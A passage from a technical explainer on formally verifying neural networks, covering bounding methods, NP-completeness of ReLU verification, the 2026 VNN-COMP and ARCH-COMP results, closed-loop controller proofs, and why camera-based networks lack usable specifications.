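In the example, this method, called linear relaxation, gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels the x and leaves y ≤ 1. This bound is exact, even without a split, because both lines are written in terms of the same input x.

Linear relaxation is not always exact. Consider

t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

This function is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line for the second is α(x − 0.5). With α = 0, the bound on t is 1, no better than interval bounds. The best choice, α = 0.25, gives 0.75, so a verifier still can't prove t ≤ 0.6. If the input range is split at x = 0.5, the second unit is inactive on the left and both units are active on the right, and the bound drops to 0.5 on each side.

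| Upper bound from | y (true maximum 1) | t (true maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after one split | 1 | 0.5 |

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, carries such lines backwards through the layers to bound the output in terms of the input. α-CROWN, a refinement, tunes the slopes automatically. Other tools use zonotopes, shapes made up of every point that can be reached from a centre by adding a multiple between −1 and 1 of each direction in a list. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a zonotope passes through the weighted sums of a layer exactly, so only the nonlinear step loses precision. The verifier in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles that step by replacing the curve with a straight line and adding an interval wide enough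 to cover the error.

All these methods are sound because the set computed at each step contains all the true values, so if the final set is within the limits, the true outputs are too. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that severe over-approximation can make such methods fail on easy problems, but reports that they work well in practice.

### Branch and bound

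Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole of X. If the bounds prove the property, it stops. If not, it looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half. It can split the range of an input, as at x = 0 above, or split on a unit, treating "active" and "inactive" as separate cases.

Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller problems. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² problems. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on units instead.

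If the bounds leave k units undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Real problems are usually much easier than this count suggests, because many units stay active, or inactive, over the whole of X, and many combinations cannot occur. In the network for y, no input makes both units active. Good bounds also eliminate large groups of cases at once. Still, the difficulty depends more on the number of undecided units than on what the network computes. Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter makes hard test problems by rewriting a network so that more of its units are undecided but its outputs stay the same.

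### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Modern work on verifying these networks largely started with Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by first treating each unit's input and output as separate variables. It then repairs the pairs that break the ReLU rule, and splits a unit into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

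The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A set of 45 small networks stands in for its table of advice. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Checking four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each makes 186 problems.

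*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Many of the proofs took the winning tool about two seconds.

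### Why no known method is fast on every network

Progress of this kind has limits for theoretical reasons. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for solving any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

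Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in X with a forbidden output is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues announced this result when they introduced Reluplex, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

One half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The proof builds a network that evaluates the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

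not(a) = 1 − a

or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

The output is the sum of the clauses' values, so with m clauses it equals m exactly when every clause is true. A verifier that could decide whether the output ever reaches m would therefore solve 3-SAT.

But the inputs are real numbers, and nothing so far forces them to be 0 or 1. If every input is 0.5, every "not" also gives 0.5, and each clause gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1. The network would report every formula as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a small test to each input to rule out such values:

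ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

They required the result to lie between 0 and a small number ε, expecting that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. However, the input x = 2ε gives 0 and passes as well. Sälzer and Lange show that when ε is at most a half, every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the test excludes nothing. Their replacement is

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5

This is the network for y, shifted along by a half and lowered by a half. It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues separately fixed their own version in 2021.

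The other half of the proof shows that the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that one could guess a bad input and run the network to check it, but they did not show that such an input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are active, which turns the network into a linear problem that fast algorithms can solve. In a longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they also derived the missing limit on the digits. The argument about active units also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem has a fast solution however many weights there are.

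Depth is not needed for the problem to be hard. Sälzer and Lange proved the same hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m units and computes

y = Σ|xᵢ − 0.5| − (number of false clauses)

when the inputs are all 0 or 1. Here |xᵢ − 0.5| is shorthand for two ReLU units. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause takes something away. The output therefore equals n/2 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The problem also stays hard when the weights and constants take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

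These are worst-case results, and trained networks need not resemble the worst case. One benchmark in the 2026 competition encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 problems.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Any result that relied on the hypothesis to show that network verification needs exponential time has lost its support. NP-completeness results do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold.

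The refutation doesn't provide a fast verifier either. The construction above turns formulas into networks, but a verifier would need the reverse translation, which has to express all the network's arithmetic in logic and can make the problem much larger. If a network with n undecided units became a formula with n² variables, a method somewhat faster than exponential in n² could still be slower than trying all 2ⁿ cases.

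### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, is the best evidence of what the tools can do. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark, a set of related problems, counts equally.

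The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP ranked 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed seven the year before. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won both years. It combines α-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), and its β part feeds the result of each split back into the bounds.

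The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

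Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding system Claude Code. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Its success suggests that building a strong verifier now takes far less human work than it used to, although the tool mostly combines techniques other groups had already developed.

The 94% includes many easy problems. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation and then stops, without any splitting. It still solved 46% of the problems, so almost half don't need an advanced tool. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) come from a single benchmark on classifying sentences, whose networks have about 4,000 weights and constants and take 30 input numbers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those problems and 91% of the rest.

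The participants also influence which benchmarks count. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the others go into a separate extended track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily favour its tool, since the team removed problems that a basic version of CROWN could already prove from at least three of the seven. But participants have little reason to vote for problems on which every tool fails, so the overall percentage is a better measure of the tools' relative strength than of how much of verification they have solved.

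### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each.

Among these errors, a false proof is more serious than an invalid counterexample. A false proof could lead someone to put an unsafe network into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time. The published totals do not separate the two. Agate's developer traced part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

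Some false proofs may also go undetected. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, treats the network as a black box, samples its outputs, and reports a proof if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet most of them earned the same points as real proofs.

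A more important case is a benchmark of two small vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123 and no other tool more than 111. ACT may have found something the others missed, but on a benchmark of ordinary image networks it proved only 35 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The vision transformer benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs, because its designers removed problems for which they could find counterexamples. Until someone checks ACT's proofs independently, the 200 are weak evidence.

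Two of the competition's benchmarks are meant to catch unsound tools. One is the set of 3-SAT formulas, whose answers are known. The other is SoundnessBench, in which the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples where ordinary searches are likely to miss them. The team's own tool received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and even the order of an addition can change the last digit. A network whose exact output is 1.5 may produce 1.5000001 on one machine and 1.4999999 on another. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, since one tool might prove the original property while another found a counterexample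 to a slightly relaxed version of it.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and one fixed program computes the output. If that output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers can't use it to penalise another tool's proof. They call this a compromise because borderline cases can still depend on how a particular program does the arithmetic.

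An assessor needs to know whether a proof covers the software that will actually run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot certify that this software is free of faults. It tests eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of network code with limited-precision arithmetic. The largest example has 170,000 weights and constants, which makes it far smaller than the biggest networks in VNN-COMP. The network verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

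Verifiers could also produce their proofs in a form that a much simpler program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for the competition, which doesn't yet require it.

### What the large networks are asked to do

The competition includes large networks such as VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGGNet16 problems. But the number of parameters is only one measure of difficulty, and the benchmark descriptions show how much the size of X matters.

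| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance check | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
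| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three of the four largest entries have many parameters but either very few inputs or, in some problems, only a handful of changed pixels. Only five numbers control the image generator's output, although it resembles a vision problem because it produces pictures of a car at a given distance. A later section covers this approach to cameras.

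In other benchmarks every pixel can change, but only slightly. The vision transformer problems allow a change of 1/255, one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. In MetaRoom, the image changes because a robot's camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 MetaRoom problems, but the movements were of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

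The results were less encouraging for the traffic sign networks, which round their internal values to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 problems using changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, and no tool proved robustness in any of them. A counterexample is still useful to engineers because it shows that the network is not robust at that image.

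Several benchmarks use problems chosen for their difficulty, so the shares left undecided overstate how often a verifier fails on ordinary test images. Kaulen gives a fairer measure in the description of another benchmark. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained with robustness proofs in mind, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. About 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time; for the worst network, the figure was 14%.

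In many of the completed checks, the network was not robust. The best of these classifiers labels 85% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify a correct and stable answer for only 60% when each pixel's brightness could change by up to two steps. When the brightness could change by up to eight steps, a network of the same design labeled 58% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35%. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and classifying them is much easier than finding pedestrians in traffic.

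### Transformers

Chatbots and many recent vision systems use transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares parts of the input by multiplying numbers that both depend on that input. Such a product is curved, unlike the straight pieces that make up a ReLU network, so a verifier needs new bounds for it. The shared-input problem also affects these products. If q lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives the same range for q × q, although a square can never be negative.

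*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two new families of linear bounds for these products, with adjustable parameters that make them tighter. The developers of NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT (2026) for large GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT. Neither approach has yet been used in the competition on a language model of realistic size. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

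*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about how a transformer handles a single input also hold for a neighbourhood of similar inputs. It uses a relative of zonotopes and is designed for models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two older language models. The method handles the products inside attention exactly in BERT-tiny, but not in GPT-2, which normalises its numbers before multiplying them. Later nonlinear steps lose precision in both models. The results also depend on the choice of X. When X included every change of up to 0.002 in BERT-tiny's numerical input, the method could not distinguish two of the model's attention heads (units that each carry out their own comparison), but it could when X was built from paraphrased sentences. Even then, a certificate covers a region of the numbers that represent a sentence, not every way of rewriting the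 sentence.

Memory is a more practical obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounding lines on a single GPU. They spread this data over several GPUs using two techniques from the training of large models. More memory lets a verifier handle a bigger network, but it doesn't make the bounds tighter.

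### Does growing scale close the gap?

People who work on verification have good reason to be optimistic. In 2017, networks with 300 units could take days to verify. By 2026, tools verified those in seconds and proved some properties of a network with 138 million parameters. GPUs, better bounds and better choices of where to split all contributed, and AI coding systems now speed up the engineering. NP-completeness did not prevent this progress and gives no reason to expect it to stop at a particular size.

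However, most of the gain in size came on problems where X is small. When thousands of inputs can vary, α,β-CROWN still leaves many problems undecided on networks with under 100,000 parameters, such as the vision transformers. Today's leading language models are much larger than GPT-2. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Coverage is a gap as well as size. The braking car in the first section needs a distance estimate that is never more than 5 m too long, on any image its camera might deliver. A local robustness proof covers only one recorded image and its near neighbours. Even a million such proofs would not cover the next wet evening, because the lighting, the road and the obstacle would differ from every recorded image by far more than a brightness step. A faster verifier would produce more of these proofs, but it would not widen the range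 of images each one covers.

Proving safety properties is much easier for networks with a few meaningful inputs. A developer of a collision-avoidance network can state properties over whole ranges of distance and speed and expect a definite answer, often within seconds. But each ACAS Xu property covers only the advice given at a single moment, while a collision depends on a series of advice and on how both aircraft move in response.

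## What changes when a learned controller or planner acts over time?

Proving that each of a controller's outputs is acceptable does not prove that the whole journey is safe. A driving network might never exceed its limit of gentle acceleration, but ten seconds of gentle acceleration can still drive the car into a lorry.

A proof about the journey also needs the equations of motion, which give the system's next state from its current state and the controller's action. The state is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop as

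xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), where uₜ = π(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t (in the first section, x stood for the disturbances), f is the equations of motion, π is the controller and uₜ is its action. Engineers use "plant" to mean the physical part of the system, which f describes.

### Following every possible journey at once

The reachable set at step t contains every state the system could be in at that step, given a set of starting states. If no reachable set up to step T contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps. Nobody can compute these sets exactly for most nonlinear plants with neural controllers, so tools compute an over-approximation, such as a box that contains every possible next state. They then use that box as the starting set for the next step.

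Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the centre of its lane and must stay within 2 m of it. At each step, a small network takes the offset x and moves the car by −x/2, which halves the offset. A simple tool calculates the ranges of the offset and the movement separately, then adds them. At the first step, the offset lies between −1 and 1 and the movement between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool gives a new offset range of −1.5 to 1.5.

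| Step | True offset | Computed offset | Proved to be within 2 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1 m | Up to 1 m | Yes |
| 1 | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1.5 m | Yes |
| 2 | Up to 0.25 m | Up to 2.25 m | No |

The car is safer after every step, but by the second step the tool can no longer prove it, because the box includes impossible cases, such as a car that is 1 m too far right and steers further right. The same kind of error occurs inside a single network when a verifier does not track that two units share an input. With repeated steps, however, each step starts from the previous step's error and increases it by half.

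A better tool keeps track of the link between offset and movement, so it calculates x − x/2 = x/2. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this with a solver called CLIPPER, which carries sloping bounds through the network and the equations of motion across many steps. The bounds are exact for this car, but for curved functions they are somewhat loose at every step.

Boxes also fit badly when the set of states rotates. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it must be about 1.4 times as wide as the square. If that box then turns by another 45 degrees, the upright box around it must be twice as wide as the square, even though the square itself, now turned by 90 degrees, would fit in a box of its original width. Akinwande and colleagues think this explains why CORA, a tool that uses more flexible shapes, beat CLIPPER on problems with turning vehicles.

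Tools can also split the starting set, as network verifiers split an input range, but halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096 pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a method meant to reduce this computation by also working backwards from the states the system should reach.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following the system step by step. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

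- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every safe state, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1

The system starts with B at or below zero. By the third condition, the next value of B is at most λ times the current one, so it is also at or below zero. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. *BarrierBench* (2025) credits the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004).

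For the car in its lane, B(x) = |x| − 1 works with λ = 1. B is at most 0 at the start and greater than 1 wherever the car is more than 2 m from the centre. Each step lowers B by |x|/2. This argument covers any number of steps, whereas the boxes failed at the second step.

The third condition contains f, so the certificate depends on the equations of motion being right for every safe state. If f describes braking on a dry road, the certificate does not prove safety on a wet one. The continuous-time version in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also needs f to calculate how fast B changes along the system's path.

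Engineers also have to find a suitable B. They often train a second neural network as B, search for states that break the conditions, and retrain it on those states. A verifier then checks the result. Li and colleagues combine the plant, the controller and the certificate into one function and use α,β-CROWN to bound it, which turns a question about behavior over time into one about a single step. But the condition must hold for that step across the whole safe region. Failing to find a certificate also doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

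A certificate also assumes that the unsafe states stay the same. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method for when a new obstacle appears after deployment. It repairs the certificate, and if necessary the controller, only near the obstacle. The method worked in every test, on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. That may be fast enough for a mining robot that passes the same obstacle every day, but it is too slow for a car when a pedestrian steps into the road.

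Lv and colleagues also assume that the plant, controller and certificate are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This lets them check a finite grid of states instead of infinitely many. A planner that switches abruptly from passing a cyclist on the left to waiting behind would break this assumption.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

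The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for systems with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools and 12 benchmarks. The organisers present the results without ranking the tools.

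The controllers are small. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes more than 12 inputs.

**Adaptive cruise control.** A neural network controls a car travelling at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 m behind a slightly faster car, which then brakes at about 2 metres per second squared. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, or 50 decisions, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is 52 m in total at 30 metres per second. All four tools proved that it does, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds.

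VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each piece of advice it might have given a second earlier. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 units and takes as input the other aircraft's relative altitude, its own aircraft's climb rate and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.

In the benchmark, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and 25 seconds away. The pilot's aircraft is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. At each of the next ten seconds, the two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically, whichever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses.

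The tools simplified the pilot's behaviour. One version always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for both versions at 19.5 feet per second, but only for the middle-acceleration version at 22.5. They found violations for both versions at the two faster rates. JuliaReach analysed only the middle-acceleration version and got the same results.

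The violations at the faster rates are weak evidence against the networks, because at those rates no advice could satisfy the property from every starting position. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot applies it immediately, an aircraft descending at 28.5 feet per second loses 35.5 feet in two seconds, and it has at most 33 feet to spare. At 25.5 feet per second it loses 29.5 feet, and the closest starting position leaves only 29.

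The proofs cover only two fixed patterns of pilot response, so they do not establish the original property, which covers every sequence of responses. A pilot may respond differently each second, and each response changes the next piece of advice.

| Benchmark | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | All four tools proved it |
| Cart with a rotating weight (three controllers) | Three tools proved all three; immrax proved two |
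| Unicycle | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| VerticalCAS | Proofs for some descent rates, violations for others |
| Single pendulum | Three tools proved it; immrax found a violation in a different version |
| Double pendulum (two controllers) | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved one; three tools found a violation in the other |
| Aeroplane | Three tools found a violation |
| Attitude control | Three tools proved it; the published table and text disagree about immrax |
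| Quadrotor | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation (two controllers) | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both; the other two tools proved one |
| Pole balanced on a cart | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set only |
| Spacecraft docking | No tool solved it as set |

The docking rule lets a spacecraft move faster when it is further from its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its computed reachable set grew until it was useless. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of starting speeds was halved. For the pole on a cart, the range of each of the four state variables was cut to 40% for CORA, which leaves under 3% of the original starting set. That controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent decisions make the over-approximation worse.

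The single pendulum also shows that a proof for one update rate may not hold for another. Three tools proved the controller correct when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. In the version that immrax analysed, the same network updates its command continuously and breaks the requirement.

Some training methods can make a controller easier to verify. Two navigation controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle, but the developers trained one on single states and the other on sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

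Better algorithms also help. Akinwande and colleagues used a solver called CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks and proved six of the eight properties that hold. CLIPPER took 79 seconds on the unicycle, while the closest earlier solvers took more than an hour. CLIPPER and the five tools compared with it all failed on docking and the quadrotor. The researchers still describe scale as the central obstacle, because current solvers can't handle the networks and plants of real applications.

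All these benchmarks make two assumptions that simplify the problem. The controller reads the exact state, so the cruise controller, for example, receives the true distance to the car in front. The organisers also supply the equations of motion, which the tools treat as correct.

### What a real driving planner adds

Commercial driving systems are moving away from these conditions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how Tesla replaced thousands of lines of driving code in 2024 with one network that maps camera images to the car's controls. Rivian is developing a similar large driving model. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which also maps raw sensor data to steering and braking, has about 10 billion parameters.

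**Other road users.** In the cruise control benchmark, the car in front follows a fixed braking command. Real drivers react to what the planner does, so f would have to describe both those drivers and the planner's own car. The proof could instead allow any behaviour within physical limits, but the reachable sets then grow very quickly. If another car on a motorway may brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, its position after three seconds is uncertain by 36 m in each direction. A planner that must avoid all those positions can hardly move in traffic. Each extra vehicle also adds at least four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The proofs above assume a fixed list of variables, but in traffic the list changes as vehicles enter and leave the scene.

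Step-by-step proofs work only when the horizon is short enough to keep the accumulated error small. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla's system runs at 36 cycles per second. A 20-minute drive therefore involves 43,200 decisions, compared with 50 in the cruise control problem. Barrier certificates have no time limit, but they require a fixed set of unsafe states, and traffic constantly changes that set.

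The planner's own errors can also build up. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that a network trained to copy human drivers may drift into situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors that can end in a collision. These errors affect how the car actually drives, whereas the growing boxes only weaken the proof.

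The equation uₜ = π(xₜ) assumes that the current state alone determines the action. The latest version of Tesla's driving software also has a memory, a compressed record of several seconds of driving, so it can act differently in two identical scenes. The equation holds again if engineers include the memory in the state, but for a large model this may add thousands of numbers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies reachability analysis to networks with memory.

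The proofs also assume that the same state always produces the same action. Guan and colleagues describe planners that produce a probability distribution over possible paths, and such planners may choose among the paths at random. A verifier could treat the random number as another input, but the proof would then fail if any possible path were dangerous, however unlikely. The alternative is to bound the probability of a dangerous choice. The bound would have to be very small, because at 36 choices per second, a one-in-a-million event happens about once every eight hours.

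Closed-loop proofs assume that the controller reads a known state. An end-to-end model has no boundary between perception and planning and may never produce a distance, so engineers have nowhere to state a condition such as the braking proof's 5 m limit. They would have to prove something about the whole path from images to steering.

Guan and colleagues point out that many models described as end-to-end still produce structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space. Engineers could set requirements for these results. However, an accurate map helps a safety proof only if the planner relies on it. When all the parts are trained together, information about a pedestrian may also reach the planner by other routes, which a proof about the map would not cover.

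### Can engineers learn the equations of motion?

If nobody can write down the plant's dynamics f, engineers can learn a model of f from data and bound its error. The proof then has to cover every plant whose behaviour stays within that bound of the learned model. Li and colleagues show that verifiers can already analyse a network in place of f, and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes reachable sets for learned plants and controllers together.

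Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, trained five networks to predict how a system moves. They used the average prediction as the model and set the error bound at three times the standard deviation of the five predictions. They then assumed that the error always takes the worst value within the bound, and calculated the states from which a controller can still keep the system safe.

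They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose true equations they knew but did not give to the method. With 300 training samples, every state the method classified as safe was safe. When they ignored the model's error, the method classified some unsafe states as safe. In a second test, a small wheeled robot carrying a load stayed inside its permitted area with the error bound and left it without one. The figures show only a few runs of the robot test.

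The guarantee holds only if the true error stays within the bound in every state, and measuring how much the networks disagree cannot establish that. Five networks trained on dry roads may all wrongly predict strong braking on ice and still agree closely. Wang and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty a heuristic and acknowledge that it may not match the real errors.

They also tried conformal prediction, which uses separate test data to set a margin that covers a chosen share of errors, here 95%. The margin was the same in every state and had to be so wide that the method found no safe states. Even so, it would not justify the guarantee, because the proof requires the margin to cover every error and this one may miss one in 20. Conformal prediction also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the test data.

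Engineers can set a firmer bound if they know a limit on how fast the true behaviour can change between measured states. They must derive that limit from physics or assume it, and they need closely spaced measurements. Measuring every combination of even ten values for each of 12 state variables would require a trillion measurements.

Learned equations are therefore most useful for modelling the vehicle itself. Engineers can measure braking on a test track with different loads, tyres and road surfaces, and restrict the proof to the conditions they measured. They can't bound other drivers' behaviour in the same way, because people may drive differently once they learn how the automated car responds to them.

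## Why is a network that reads camera images harder still to verify?

The closed-loop proofs so far assume that the controller receives the exact state, but a camera-based controller receives an array of pixels. To extend the proofs to it, an engineer would have to describe every image the camera could deliver in each state, and a verifier would have to bound the outputs of a larger network over all those images. Nobody knows how to write that description, although better tools do make the bounding faster.

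### The missing specification

For a pedestrian detector N, the natural property to prove is

N(x) = "pedestrian" for every image x in P

where P is the set of images that contain a pedestrian. A grayscale image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, so a verifier needs P as equations or inequalities over those numbers. Nobody can write them. A given pixel may be bright because of a white coat, a headlamp or a puddle, and the same pedestrian one pixel further left gives a different list.

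Breaking the concept of a pedestrian into parts doesn't solve the problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* considers a rule that defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, torso, arms and head. A computer can't check the rule against an image until someone defines a leg in pixels, which is no easier than defining a pedestrian in pixels. The paper calls this the grounding problem.

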